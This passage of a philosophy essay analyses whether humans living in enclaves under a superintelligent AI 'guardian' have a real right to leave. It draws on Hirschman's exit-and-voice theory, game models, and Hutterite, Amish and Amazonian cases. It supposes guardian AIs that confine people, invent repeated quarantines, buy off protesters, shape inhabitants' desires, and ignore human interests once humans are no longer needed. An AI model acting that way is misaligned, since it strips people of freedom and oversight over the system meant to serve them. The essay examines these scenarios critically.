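Locke's point also applies to Emma, the emulated mind confined in OpenMind's research center. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) count her confinement as a loss of freedom even when she is not trying to escape. Her rarely trying is weak evidence that she is content, because OpenMind shapes what she wants. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. Bradley and Saad suggest that OpenMind might eventually shape her psychology so thoroughly that she would consent to constant surveillance if asked. They argue that such consent would be objectionable because it rests on earlier deception and brainwashing. The same objection would apply if inhabitants of an enclave told visitors they had no wish to leave, but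 their guardian had given them that attitude.

OpenMind could try to make up for confining Emma by giving her a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. If he punches a colleague in the nose, he cannot justify it by pointing out that he once supported her pay raise, even if the raise did her more good than the punch did harm. By the same reasoning, excellent food and medicine would not justify a locked border. They might, however, give an inhabitant a reason to agree to the border in advance, and the argument would not rule out an agreement that she made freely and could later withdraw.

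Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* goes further and argues that nobody in captivity can be truly happy. It recalls the defenders of American slavery who claimed that enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His testimony is a strong reason to distrust a captor's reports about his captives' feelings, but it doesn't show that a captive can never be happy. The argument against captivity is easier to defend without that claim, because the man in Locke's example is glad to be in the room even though he is locked in.

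### A self-governing people with a shut border

If people must have an open exit to avoid being captives, then everyone behind a shut border is a captive, however well they govern themselves. Suppose a navy surrounds an island and turns back every boat. The islanders grow their own food, make their own laws and have nothing else to do with the navy. They are confined, and Locke would say they are not at liberty to go. But they do not rely on the navy for their basic needs, and it controls little of what they do on land. They are therefore not captives by Gruen's definition, and it would be more natural to call them blockaded.

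So a shut border does not make captives of every population, but it may be enough to do so in an enclave, because the inhabitants already rely on the guardian for their safety, and perhaps for energy and food. The guardian also has a good deal of control, since it decides who crosses the border and could overrule the council at any time. Of Gruen's three conditions, confinement is the one the guardian can most easily remove while still protecting the enclave.

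The case becomes harder if the inhabitants shut the border themselves. Suppose 700,000 of the one million are voters, and 600,000 vote to have the guardian lock it. In a 1962 interview reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin explained why people disagree about such cases. In one sense, freedom means that each person has the fullest opportunity to live her own life. In the other, it means that the source of authority lies in "me – or in us", and the amount of control matters comparatively little. Berlin saw no way to reconcile the two.

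The vote matters because the guardian is no longer imposing its own will, and a later vote could reopen the border. But a woman among the 100,000 who voted against the lock still cannot leave. If she is a captive when the guardian locks her in on its own initiative, it is hard to see how her neighbors' votes could change that; they only make her neighbors her captors too. The exit condition therefore has to belong to individuals, and it has to hold against the enclave's own government as well as the guardian.

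Someone who voted for the lock and now regrets it is a less clear case. She has less to complain about because she helped to close the door, but Berlin's argument still applies to her, because she cannot leave now, whatever she wanted on the day of the vote.

### Quarantine

Quarantine is a second challenge to the idea that a protected enclave must allow exit. Suppose an infectious disease breaks out in the enclave and the guardian closes the border for forty days. The inhabitants are confined, the guardian controls their movements, and they rely on it for supplies. All of Gruen's conditions seem to hold, yet few people would say that the guardian had taken the inhabitants captive. Delon warns that a good account of captivity must not count every instance of legal coercion or emergency medical care as captivity. His own account requires restrictions that are significant relative to what a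 being of that kind needs to live well. Forty days without travel would not usually be significant in this sense, although forty years would.

Berlin, by contrast, accepts in the same interview that security and the need to stop one person from destroying the freedom of others are adequate reasons for controlling people, but he adds that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom". On his view, the guardian is right to quarantine the inhabitants, even though the quarantine makes them less free.

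In *Calling a trade-off a trade-off in arguments for cat confinement*, Glanville, Hampton and Sandøe (2025) discuss the claim that keeping cats permanently indoors is good for both wildlife and the cats. They find the benefit to wildlife almost beyond dispute, but the claimed benefit to cats misleading, because it equates an animal's welfare with its physical health. A guardian that closes an enclave's border to protect outsiders from a disease should likewise admit that the inhabitants are losing their freedom to leave for the sake of other people's safety, and not tell them that confinement is good for them.

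Human rights law already allows governments to restrict departures on a few grounds, including public health, so the exit condition can allow quarantine without becoming meaningless. The danger has to be specific, and the border has to reopen when the danger passes. These limits are much harder to apply to a superintelligence. The guardian could announce a new disease whenever the old one ended, and nine forty-day quarantines in a row would keep the border shut for 360 days of the year. In a human state, independent doctors can examine the evidence, but the inhabitants of an enclave might have no means of checking a diagnosis that a far more intelligent being had made, or even invented. Nobody has proposed a good solution. A partial safeguard would be to let an inhabitant leave for an isolated place outside, where she could not infect anyone. If the guardian refused that too, its stated reason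 would look doubtful.

### An unlocked enclave without a say

Now suppose the guardian leaves the border open but abolishes the council. The guardian then decides what the schools teach, which medical treatments are available and where people may build houses. Its decisions are usually wise. Anyone who dislikes them may leave by any of the four exits.

These inhabitants are not captives by Gruen's definition, because they are not confined, and their situation meets the full exit condition, yet something still seems wrong. Bradley and Saad help to identify the problem by listing Emma's disenfranchisement separately from her confinement. Emma cannot vote, own property or make binding contracts of her own accord, and they argue that a rational agent has a significant interest in having a say over the social arrangements that affect her. If disenfranchisement and confinement are different wrongs,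 a right to leave would correct only the confinement.

Many of the inhabitants were born in the enclave, and it may be the only human society left. Someone who objects to one school rule would have to give up her friends, her language and perhaps her body to escape it, so most people will put up with a great deal before leaving. The guardian could compare itself to a hotel manager, since hotel guests have no vote on the menu or the price of a room and nobody thinks the manager oppresses them. But guests chose the hotel and have homes to return to. Threatening to leave might win the inhabitants some influence, though only if the guardian minds losing them.

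Donaldson and Kymlicka, in *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries*, ask what just relations with cows, pigs and chickens would look like once people stopped confining and killing them. They argue that safe refuge is a noble aim but falls short of building a new society together. They would like sanctuaries to treat residents less as refugees and more as citizens who help decide how the community lives. In their wider theory, which they defend against critics in Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), domesticated animals become members of a society they share with humans, while wild animals have sovereignty over their own territories.

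An enclave could follow either model, with its inhabitants helping to govern the larger civilization or governing their own territory without interference from it. The enclave without a council offers neither, so its residents are like refugees whose host treats them well and lets them leave whenever they like.

Delon raises another doubt about whether an unlocked border is enough, since animals can be captive without a cage. The Pacific and several freeways hem in the mountain lions of the Santa Monica Mountains near Los Angeles. Mallards that live on food from people become tamer and can no longer manage without it. If people stopped feeding them, only the ducks would suffer. Delon calls this "pervasive captivity" and thinks it extends even to nature reserves. People in an enclave could be captives in this sense if its open gate led only to land covered in machinery.

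Mountain lions confined by freeways differ from a people on a remote island without boats because somebody built the freeways. Delon follows the philosopher Andreas Schmidt in holding that an obstacle makes someone unfree only if some moral agent could have prevented it or could remove it. This supports extending the exit condition to exits that founders or guardians deliberately put out of reach, such as travel from kh's distant galaxy, and perhaps to exits they closed through carelessness.

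### What survives of the exit condition

These tests support a narrower claim than the original. A guardian holds competent adults captive if they rely on it to live and it keeps them from leaving for longer than a specific danger to others requires. They are captives even if they are happy, a majority of them voted for the arrangement, and the guardian protects them from everything else. Opening the border ends their captivity, unless someone has made the land beyond it impassable, but it doesn't give them a share in government or any guarantee that the guardian won't close the border again.

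This claim fits a right to leave much better than a right to self-transformation. Delon judges captivity against the flourishing a creature can reach without becoming a different kind of creature. By that standard, an inhabitant who may travel anywhere but may not upload her mind or multiply her memory is no more a captive than people are today. Bradley and Saad likewise classify OpenMind's limits on Emma's ability to improve herself and change her own values as "stunting", a wrong distinct from confinement. Someone who believes in a right to self-transformation can appeal to a person's authority over her own body and mind, but the concept of captivity gives that right little support.

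The right to leave and the right to transform oneself can still depend on each other in practice. If no human body could survive outside the enclave, uploading might be the only way to leave, and a council that banned it would confine people as effectively as a guardian that locked the gate. Under the Exodus Accord, transformation depends on leaving, because enhancement is permitted only in space. If the ships stopped flying, the schoolteacher who wanted a faster memory could no longer get one, even without a new law against it.

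## Would the power to leave give inhabitants any hold over the guardian?

If the guardian abolished the council but left the border open, the inhabitants could still threaten to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the standard account of such threats, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, organization or state gets worse, its customers, members or citizens can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaint, protest or vote, which he called voice.

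### How leaving affects complaining

In Hirschman's account, when the quality of a product drops, some customers buy elsewhere, revenue falls, and the managers look for the cause. This signal works best when some customers are alert and others are slow to react. If everyone left at once, the firm would go bankrupt before it could fix anything, and if nobody left, the managers might not notice the problem. Managers can learn what has gone wrong from complaints but not from falling sales, though complaining takes more effort and often requires many people to act together.

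The first people to leave are often those who care most about quality, and they would also have complained most effectively. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the railways served their customers badly even though trucks competed with them. The merchants who most needed prompt delivery switched to trucks, so the railways lost their sharpest critics. The departures did not alarm the railway managers, who could rely on public money to cover the lost revenue. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Schoppa retells a similar example about public schools, where officials may welcome the quiet once the parents who complain have moved their children to private schools.

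Hirschman called an organization like this a "lazy monopoly". It would rather be left in peace than improve, so it benefits from a little competition that draws away its most troublesome customers. He saw the same pattern in Latin American rulers who encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

A guardian could do this too. Suppose 2,000 of the one million inhabitants organize a campaign against the guardian's use of a river, and the guardian offers each of them a comfortable life outside. If they accept, the campaign collapses and the guardian keeps using the river. The open border has then made the enclave easier to rule, even though the guardian respected everyone's right to leave.

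Exit can also strengthen voice, because a complaint is taken more seriously when the person making it could go elsewhere. Which effect is stronger depends partly on what Hirschman called loyalty, an attachment that makes people stay longer than they otherwise would. Loyalty keeps the alert members inside long enough to complain, and it makes their threat to leave more alarming because they plainly do not want to go. But the threat works only if they would eventually leave, and a guardian able to shape people's attachments could produce inhabitants who never would.

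Hirschman's theory is easier to illustrate than to test. Schoppa recalls that the political theorist Brian Barry called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler", which Hirschman could use to explain almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out that people face two choices, whether to leave and whether to speak, so they can protest on their way out or stay and say nothing. *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), a review of later research, found the results "somewhat disappointing" and attributed this to the hidden complexity of the three concepts, each of which covers several different things.

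### A game of taking, protesting and leaving

Hirschman usually had accidental decline in mind, which managers would want to repair if they knew about it. A guardian might instead take something from the inhabitants on purpose. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game in which a state does this to a citizen.

The state has already taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen, for example by raising her taxes. She can leave, protest or put up with the loss. Leaving is worth E to her, which depends on her prospects elsewhere. Protesting lowers her payoff by c, whether or not it succeeds. If the state ignores her protest, she can still leave or stay. The state gains an extra L if she stays, because she keeps investing, paying taxes or supporting the government.

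| What happens | Citizen gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She puts up with the loss | 0 | 1 + L |
| She protests, and the state returns the benefit | 1 − c | L |
| She protests, the state ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She protests, the state ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

The game can be solved backward from the last move. Once the state has ignored her protest, the citizen has lost c whatever she does next, so she leaves only if E is above 0. If it isn't, the state can ignore her and keep both the benefit and the citizen. If E is above 0, the state gets 1 by ignoring her and L by returning the benefit, so it returns the benefit only if L is greater than 1. The citizen can work this out in advance, so she protests only if the state would return the benefit and success, worth 1 − c, is at least as good as leaving.

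Suppose leaving is worth E = 0.5 to her and protesting lowers her payoff by c = 0.2. If keeping her is worth L = 2 to the state, it would rather return the benefit and keep her than lose her and keep the benefit, which is worth 1. She therefore protests, gets the benefit back and ends up with 0.8. If L is only 0.1, the state would ignore a protest, because returning the benefit would leave it with 0.1 instead of 1. Protesting first and leaving afterward would get her 0.3, so she leaves at once for 0.5 and the state keeps the benefit.

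A guardian that needs nothing from humans resembles the second state. The open border is still worth something to the inhabitant, who would get 0 if she had to stay, but it doesn't change how the guardian behaves or help anyone who remains.

The same conclusion follows if protest wins only part of what is at stake. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats voice as members' capacity to take part in setting policy, which gives them a share of the surplus gained by avoiding exit. A guardian that loses nothing when people leave has no reason to offer them a share to keep them.

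Clark and colleagues wrote about human governments, and their closest parallel to such a guardian is a state funded by oil. It does not need its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to accept limits on its power in return for them. They add that oil has not undermined democracy in Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom or the United States, where democratic institutions were well established before the oil money arrived. This suggests that people should settle the terms of an enclave while the AI still depends on them. But even Norway's oil-rich government needs Norwegian judges, police officers and voters. A guardian that no longer needed humans could ignore the old terms without anyone's cooperation.

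In a longer version of the game, the state first decides whether to take the benefit. If L is 2 and the citizen could leave, the state does best not to take it, so she never has to protest. Clark and colleagues' example is the Wallenberg family, who reportedly controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". Silence in an enclave would therefore be hard to interpret. The inhabitants might be so valuable to the guardian that it never takes anything from them, or they might have given up complaining, knowing it would ignore them.

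Clark and colleagues also consider a state that cannot tell which citizens could leave. Citizens with nowhere to go can then bluff by threatening to leave, and the state may give way. Inhabitants would probably find it much harder to bluff a superintelligence that knew their savings, families and fears.

The inhabitants are in a slightly better position if we drop the game's assumption that the benefit is worth 1 to both sides. Something that matters greatly to an inhabitant may be nearly worthless to a very rich guardian. Suppose a public garden is worth 1 to her and only 0.05 to the guardian. With L still at 0.1, which is more than 0.05, the guardian would return the garden to keep her. A guardian that valued its inhabitants only a little might therefore give way on many things that are important to them, but it would not give way on anything it badly wanted for itself, which could include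 the enclave's land and energy.

### Whether exit empowers people

In *Voting with Your Feet*, the political theorist Mark Warren (2011) argues that chances to leave give people power and should be as central to the design of a democracy as votes are. Leaving can be an easy and effective form of power, particularly for people who have no voice, and the possibility of losing people can make leaders more responsive. Schoppa explains that Warren thinks mainly people with education, time and organization make themselves heard in large societies, while others tend to fall silent. Warren would therefore have governments make leaving affordable, for example with vouchers that let parents choose another school.

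*Exit, Voice, and Democracy* (2011), a post on the blog Abandoned Footnotes, praises the argument but objects that the state has to supply the means for most of these exits. A guaranteed minimum income may free a worker from a bad employer, but it makes her more reliant on the government that pays it. The post also criticizes Warren for saying little about leaving the state itself. Relying on the state for the means of exit is a more serious problem in an enclave, where the guardian might have to provide the ship, the fuel and the place to live. The guardian could then withdraw that support whenever the inhabitants' threat to leave began to influence it.

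Warren's argument does apply to the enclave's own government. The council needs doctors, teachers and voters, so its L may well be above 1. If it banned enhancement clinics and 300 of the enclave's 3,000 doctors prepared to leave, it might reconsider. *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason* (Vallier 2018) defends this kind of pressure for people who believe their state cannot justify its laws to all its citizens. By leaving, they can push the state to change those laws, sometimes more effectively than by deliberating. An open border could therefore protect inhabitants from the council even if it gave them no hold over the guardian. This protection would weaken if the guardian used machines to replace every doctor who left.

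Schoppa thinks that Warren neglects voice, and that Clark and colleagues do too. He argues that people who cannot leave also gain power, because they have more reason to organize. His example is a dictator who wonders whether it is safe to charge five times as much for water. People cannot live without water or find it cheaper elsewhere, so a small protest may quickly become a mass revolt. On Schoppa's account, leaders respond when leaving is very easy and when it is impossible, but much less in between. A border that let only some people out might be the worst arrangement for those who stayed, because it would take away potential organizers without hurting the ruler enough to force a change.

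But the dictator in this example fears a revolt. The guardian would have nothing to fear from one, so it could raise the price of water as far as it liked.

Schoppa's other argument is more useful to the inhabitants. Rulers and citizens often share some interests, and a ruler may not know how a policy affects people until they complain. He cites research on agricultural societies where the soil varied so much from place to place that rulers could not judge how much tax the peasants could bear. These rulers were more likely to set up advisory councils. A guardian that meant well could also learn from complaints, even if the inhabitants could not threaten to leave. A superintelligence might already know most of what they would tell it. But it might not know what they would decide together after a long argument, since they would not know themselves until they had argued.

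The anarchist writer Carson puts voice before exit for a different reason. Some things, such as a workplace, a local power grid or a shared house, need a single policy for everyone who uses them. If those people have no vote, they can only submit to the owner or leave. An enclave would have many such shared things, including its air, energy supply and border, and a right to leave would not settle how to run them.

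Having a voice does not guarantee influence either. *Effective Voice* (2020), a paper on online communities, distinguishes effective voice, which is binding under transparent procedures, from the much more common "affective voice". Unlike a petition to the guardian, a council vote is binding, but only on matters the guardian leaves to the council and only for as long as the guardian allows.

Some people would speak up anyway. In a 1974 article, reprinted in a health-policy journal as *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), Hirschman wrote that he had come to think he had underrated voice, because the effort of taking part can itself become a benefit. In the game, this would make c negative. If c were −0.1 and L were 0.1, the citizen would get 0.6 by protesting before she left and 0.5 by leaving quietly, so she would protest. The state would still ignore her, because her enjoyment of the protest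 doesn't change its gains or losses.

### When the guardian would mind losing people

Threatening to leave would give the inhabitants more leverage if the guardian wanted people to live in the enclave, much as a conservationist wants wolves to stay in a reserve. It might want this because it valued diversity, as Van Belle conjectures a superintelligence might. A guardian that cared only about the inhabitants' welfare, however, would treat them well without any threat and would be glad to see them leave for somewhere better.

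Unfortunately, such a guardian also has a reason to close the border. The game treats E as fixed, but a guardian that controls the border can push it down to 0 or below. When L is 2 and the border is open, the guardian does best to leave the inhabitant's benefit alone, and gets 2. If it closes the border, it can take the benefit and still keep her, and gets 3, a gain of 1. When L is 0.1 and the border is open, the guardian takes the benefit, she leaves, and it gets 1. Closing the border raises that to 1.1, a gain of only 0.1.

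The gain from closing the border equals L, up to a maximum of 1. A guardian that needs nothing from the inhabitants has no such reason to keep them in, but they also have no leverage over it. A guardian that needs them enough to give in to a threat to leave has the most to gain by locking them in, as East Germany did in 1961. Keeping the border open therefore requires something besides that threat, such as the guardian's own principles or the objections of other AIs.

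The inhabitants would also need to act together. If a guardian wanted at least 100,000 people in an enclave of a million, 900,000 could leave before it lost anything it cared about. One person's threat to leave would therefore have no effect, though a threat by nearly everyone might. Organizing a mass departure is difficult because each person would rather let others take the risk and then enjoy whatever the guardian conceded. Clark and colleagues assume that a group has already solved this problem, but Schoppa replies that solving it is central to politics.

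### Rivals and witnesses

Competition between guardians could strengthen the inhabitants' hold by raising both E and L. E would rise if a second guardian offered its own enclave, because leaving the first would then be worth more. L would rise too if the guardians had some reason to want residents, such as an agreement between them that allotted territory by population. Somin (2012), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom*, argues that a person choosing where to live makes a decision that is very likely to affect the outcome. A woman who moves between enclaves changes the rules she lives under as soon as she arrives, whereas one ballot in an election with 700,000 voters almost never decides the result.

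But guardians would not compete for residents they had no use for, however many guardians there were. Competition also does little to help if all the choices are bad. Hirschman noted that firms with the same fault can keep replacing the dissatisfied customers they lose with those leaving their rivals. In Schoppa's version, three carmakers all produce unsafe cars. Guardians could also agree not to admit one another's inhabitants, which would lower E again.

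Even real competition might do little for people who could not easily move. If E rose to 0.9 while c stayed at 0.2, the citizen would rather leave than win a protest worth 0.8. Clark and colleagues similarly describe wealthy parents who could force a public school to reform but pay for a private one instead. A guardian that needed residents and foresaw their departure would avoid provoking them. But if it misjudged them, the people with the best offers elsewhere would leave without protesting, and their neighbors would lose their help.

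A guardian that had no use for its inhabitants might still care about its reputation, because other AIs might refuse to make agreements with it if they saw it break its promises to humans. Suppose each person who left in protest reduced the guardian's payoff by r through lost trust. Ignoring a protest would then be worth 1 − r to it, so it would give way if L + r were greater than 1. With L at 0.1, r would have to be above 0.9. A much smaller r would be enough to keep the border open, because closing it would gain this guardian only 0.1. Reputation might therefore protect the right to leave more easily than it would win concessions for those who stayed.

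Foreign aid is a rough human parallel, since donors sometimes press a government to treat its citizens better. Clark and colleagues conclude that this can work when the government depends on the aid and the donors want reform and can credibly threaten to stop paying. Donors who need the government as an ally cannot make that threat, which may be why studies link aid with democratic reform after the Cold War but not during it. Even successful pressure tends to bring only limited change, such as legalizing opposition parties but keeping them weak. A guardian under similar pressure might keep a border crossing open for visitors to inspect while quietly discouraging anyone from using it.

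The other AIs would also need to know why people were leaving. Someone who leaves without explanation could be escaping mistreatment or looking for adventure. If she says publicly that she left because the guardian took her home, she may damage its reputation, provided her listeners believe her and have dealings with the guardian that they are willing to give up.

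## What must inhabitants know and own before they can really leave?

An inhabitant who wants to leave in protest may lack the knowledge, money or destination she needs, even if the border is open. Political philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about whether a merely formal right to leave is enough. Their arguments concerned religious and ethnic minorities such as the Hutterites and the Amish, but most also apply to an enclave.

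### How much may leaving cost?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas holds that formal exit is enough. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that Kukathas pictures a liberal society as a sea and its associations as islands. Each association may set and enforce rules as strict as its members like, and members who won't comply must leave. The society is liberal because people can move between islands and found new ones.

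But a woman from a strict sect might find the outside world too baffling to manage in. The Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*, another review of Kukathas's work, quotes his reply. He agrees that leaving can be extremely costly, but thinks she is still free to decide whether to bear the cost: "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom."

Having more to lose by leaving does not always make a person less free to leave. A surgeon who would lose an enormous salary by resigning is as free to resign as a cleaner who would lose a small one. Otherwise, a guardian who made the enclave more pleasant would make its inhabitants less free, because they would have more to lose by going.

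Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political theorist, thought arguments of this kind ignore what happens inside the home. Okin (1997), in *Multiculturalismo e femminismo*, the Italian translation of her essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?", objects that defenders of group rights treat each group as a single unit and overlook differences of power between its men and women. In some of the societies she discusses, many women have no affordable alternative to marriage. She also quotes the leader of a small polygamous Jewish community in the mountains of Yemen, who evidently thought isolation helped the men control the women. He said that if the community moved to Israel, the men would lose their hold on their daughters, wives and sisters.

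Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) argues that in many groups, girls get less schooling than boys, learn early to put domestic duties first, and marry young under rules that make divorce difficult. The people with the most reason to leave are therefore often the least able to. A woman may also never seriously consider leaving, because she could lose her family and everything familiar to her.

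Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, compares leaving a group with leaving a country. Few people think that a state may oppress its citizens as long as they can emigrate. Green accepts that a person may freely take a large risk, but asks whether leaving a group is so much safer than leaving a state that group members need no rights besides exit. Leaving an enclave would be at least as hard as emigrating, and some inhabitants might have to give up their bodies to do it. Kukathas would still forbid groups to treat members in cruel, inhuman or degrading ways, which Green finds hard to reconcile with the rest of Kukathas's argument, since people who could leave would not need this ban if the freedom to leave were enough protection.

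Brian Barry's *Culture and Equality* (2001) distinguishes three kinds of cost in leaving a group. Intrinsic costs follow from no longer being a member, as when a former Catholic can no longer receive the sacraments. Associative costs arise when other people act within their rights, such as by ending a friendship. External costs are losses that the group has no right to impose, such as depriving a former member of her livelihood. Barry thinks a liberal state must accept the first two kinds but should act against the third.

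The same loss can be a different kind of cost depending on who causes it. If a mother refuses to speak to her daughter after the daughter leaves the enclave, the cost is associative, and nobody should force the mother to talk. If the guardian blocks their calls, the daughter loses her mother just as completely, but the cost is external and the guardian could remove it.

Kukathas could answer that the daughter is free to leave despite any of these losses, whoever imposes them. That is hard to accept when someone imposes a loss specifically to keep her. A guardian that threatened to stop her mother's medical treatment if she left would be confining her much as if it had locked the gate.

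What she would lose by leaving affects what we can infer from her staying, even if nobody imposed that loss. If leaving is easy and she stays, she probably prefers the enclave, but if she would have no income and never see her children again, she might stay while hating every rule. Kukathas's standard can therefore help show whether anyone is holding her, but it cannot show that she accepts how the guardian treats her.

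In "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992), Kukathas wrote that a substantive freedom to leave a community depends on a wider society that is open to those who leave. An enclave might not have such a society around it.

### Many doors and few places

The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food to survive, but his only choices are trivial ones, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. Raz contrasts him with a woman on a small island where a fierce animal constantly hunts her, so that all her choices are about staying alive. Raz thinks neither is autonomous, because an autonomous person needs varied options, including some that shape her life, and cannot spend all her time trying to survive.

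By this standard, the number of exits from an enclave is a poor measure of their value. If a guardian offered transport to 300 settlements that were all identical dormitories, the inhabitants would have little more choice than the man in the pit. If they could leave only for a desert with ten days' supply of air, their situation would be closer to the hunted woman's. Staying must also be an adequate option. Someone who leaves because the guardian has cut off her food is fleeing, so her departure is no evidence of which life she would have chosen.

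An exit can also be adequate for each person but not for the group. In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes ten people in a locked room with a single key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door would close for good after one person went through. Nobody tries to leave. Cohen concludes that each of the ten is free to go, since nobody would get in her way, but that they are collectively unfree, because once one left, the other nine would have to stay. He thought workers under capitalism were in this position. Almost any worker could escape by starting a small business, but only because few others were trying to.

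In the enclave of one million, the border might be open to everyone, but the only ship might have 500 berths a year. Any one inhabitant could book a berth, but moving the whole population would take 2,000 years. This would also weaken the threat of a mass departure, since a guardian content with 100,000 inhabitants would still have that many after 1,800 years.

A defender of the guardian could reply that every exit has limited capacity, and that a city's residents are not captives just because the trains could not carry them all out in one morning. But a railway can run more trains if more people want to leave. If 5,000 inhabitants applied each year and the ship stayed the same size, the waiting list would grow by 4,500 a year. After ten years it would hold 45,000 people, or 90 years of departures, and a middle-aged person joining it would have only formal exit. When few people apply, as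 in Cohen's room, nobody finds out whether the guardian would add a second ship.

### Leaving with nothing

Hutterite colonies in Canada show how people can live in reasonable comfort and still lack the means to leave. These are Christian farming communities of about 100 people who hold all property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada heard the case of several members of the Interlake Colony in Manitoba who had joined another faith, the Radio Church of God. The colony expelled them, and they asked the court to declare that they were still members, wind up the colony and divide its assets equally among both sides.

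The court refused. According to the judge in *Wipf v. The Queen* (1973), a later tax case, the majority held that the colony had validly expelled them under articles of association they had signed voluntarily. Justice Ritchie regarded the colony as an arm of the church, not a partnership whose members could claim a share. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion, and that the property rule made this almost impossible for a Hutterite.

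The rule also applies to people who leave by choice. Under the Hutterite constitution quoted in *Wipf v. The Queen*, former members have no claim on the colony's property, including whatever they brought when they joined. Esau, in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*, notes that a Hutterite usually works for the colony from childhood. Unless the colony makes a gift, someone who leaves has only the skills they happen to have learned. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, reports that Kymlicka, too, concluded that the Hutterites' common property conflicts with individual autonomy.

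Better procedures did not solve the problem in a second case, in which Manitoba's Lakeside Colony expelled several members for insubordination. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's 1992 judgment, the colony's lawyers wrote to three of them, ordering them off the land before the date of a planned hearing by a higher church court. The judges voided the expulsions because the colony had not given adequate notice. Esau recounts that the colony then gave proper notice and expelled them again, and a Manitoba court upheld the new expulsions. The members had lived in the colony all their lives but received no share of its property.

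The Hutterites had a serious argument against paying members who leave. If ten of a colony's 100 members could each take a hundredth of its assets, the rest might have to sell a tenth of the farm and could find it hard to go on holding everything in common. But colonies do pay for some departures. When a colony grows too large, some of its members found a "daughter" colony with money and materials from the old one. After a split in the church during the 1990s, leaders of the two factions agreed to end their lawsuits by dividing the assets of the disputed colonies in proportion to numbers. So common property does not rule out paying people who leave, but the colonies paid for groups that stayed Hutterite and owed nothing to a person who left on her own.

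The inhabitants could be in a similar position. The guardian might supply everything they need inside the enclave, so a family could live in luxury yet own nothing useful beyond the border. Of the designs for enclaves, only Moravec's includes a payment to help people who leave start again.

The exit condition requires only that nobody stop them, so whether a guardian also owes them such a payment is a separate question. Ben-Porath, writing about cultural minorities, treats both the right to exit and the wider society's commitment to make exit possible as key parts of democratic theory. The philosopher Michael Otsuka demands more in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004). He imagines an archipelago with fast, cheap travel and so many good islands that anybody who rejects every existing society can have an island to herself. Those who settle an island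 must leave "enough and as good" for everyone else. Under these conditions, he accepts that people could voluntarily become subjects even of an oppressive regime. The objection on Crooked Timber is that some regimes would be illegitimate however easily their subjects could leave.

Otsuka's condition supports helping the inhabitants leave. If AIs have taken all the land and energy beyond the border, they have taken what people would otherwise have used to build a life there, so paying for someone's departure would be compensation rather than charity. The payment would also cost a guardian far less, relative to its wealth, than it would cost a colony of 100 farmers. It would be more secure if each inhabitant were granted it at adulthood and an AI other than the guardian held it, because the guardian could not then withdraw it from people who planned to leave in protest.

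### Children who have never chosen

Most inhabitants would be born in the enclave, and their schooling would strongly affect whether they could live anywhere else. The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers kept their 14- and 15-year-old children at home after eighth grade because they believed high school would draw them away from their religion. A court fined each of them five dollars.

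The Supreme Court sided with the fathers on religious freedom grounds. Chief Justice Burger argued that another year or two of high school would help the children little compared with the harm it would do to the Amish way of life. The children were learning farming and domestic work at home, and he saw no evidence that those who later left the community were unable to support themselves.

Justice Douglas dissented in part because he thought the court had considered the parents' wishes and neglected the children's. One daughter, Frieda Yoder, had testified that high school was against her own religious beliefs, so he agreed with the decision about her father. The other two families' children had not testified, and Douglas wanted a court to hear from them first. He argued that a child whose parents kept her out of high school might never be able to become a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer.

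Joel Feinberg's "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) describes rights that children will have as adults but cannot yet exercise, such as choosing a career or a religion. Adults hold these rights in trust and can violate them in advance by closing off the options, for example through an education that prepares a child for only one way of life.

Burger could assume that a young carpenter who left the Amish would find people nearby who needed carpenters. A child who left the enclave couldn't count on anyone outside needing her skills, and perhaps no ordinary school could prepare her for life among superintelligences. Keeping her future open would at least mean telling her what exists outside and not raising her to think that leaving is shameful. The choice would be harder if some enhancement worked only on young brains. She would lose the chance to have it if her parents waited until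 she could decide for herself, but if they enhanced her, she could never find out what it was like to grow up as an ordinary human. Feinberg's principle doesn't settle which future they should keep open.

### Choosing against a world one has not seen

Adults can also know too little to choose. The clearest human example is the dispute over isolated peoples, mainly in the Amazon, who avoid contact with outsiders. In 2015 the anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert Walker argued in the journal *Science* that governments should plan peaceful contact with these groups, with doctors there from the start and staying for a long time. They thought that small, isolated populations were unlikely to survive in the long run, since loggers, miners and disease would reach them anyway, and that these groups would probably choose contact if they fully understood their situation.

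Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, replied that isolated groups can survive if governments protect their land, and that these groups should decide whether to make contact. After earlier contacts, diseases such as influenza and measles often killed a large part of a group. Policy has mostly followed this view. Since 1987, Brazil has avoided starting contact unless a group is in serious danger, and India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have driven visitors away with arrows.

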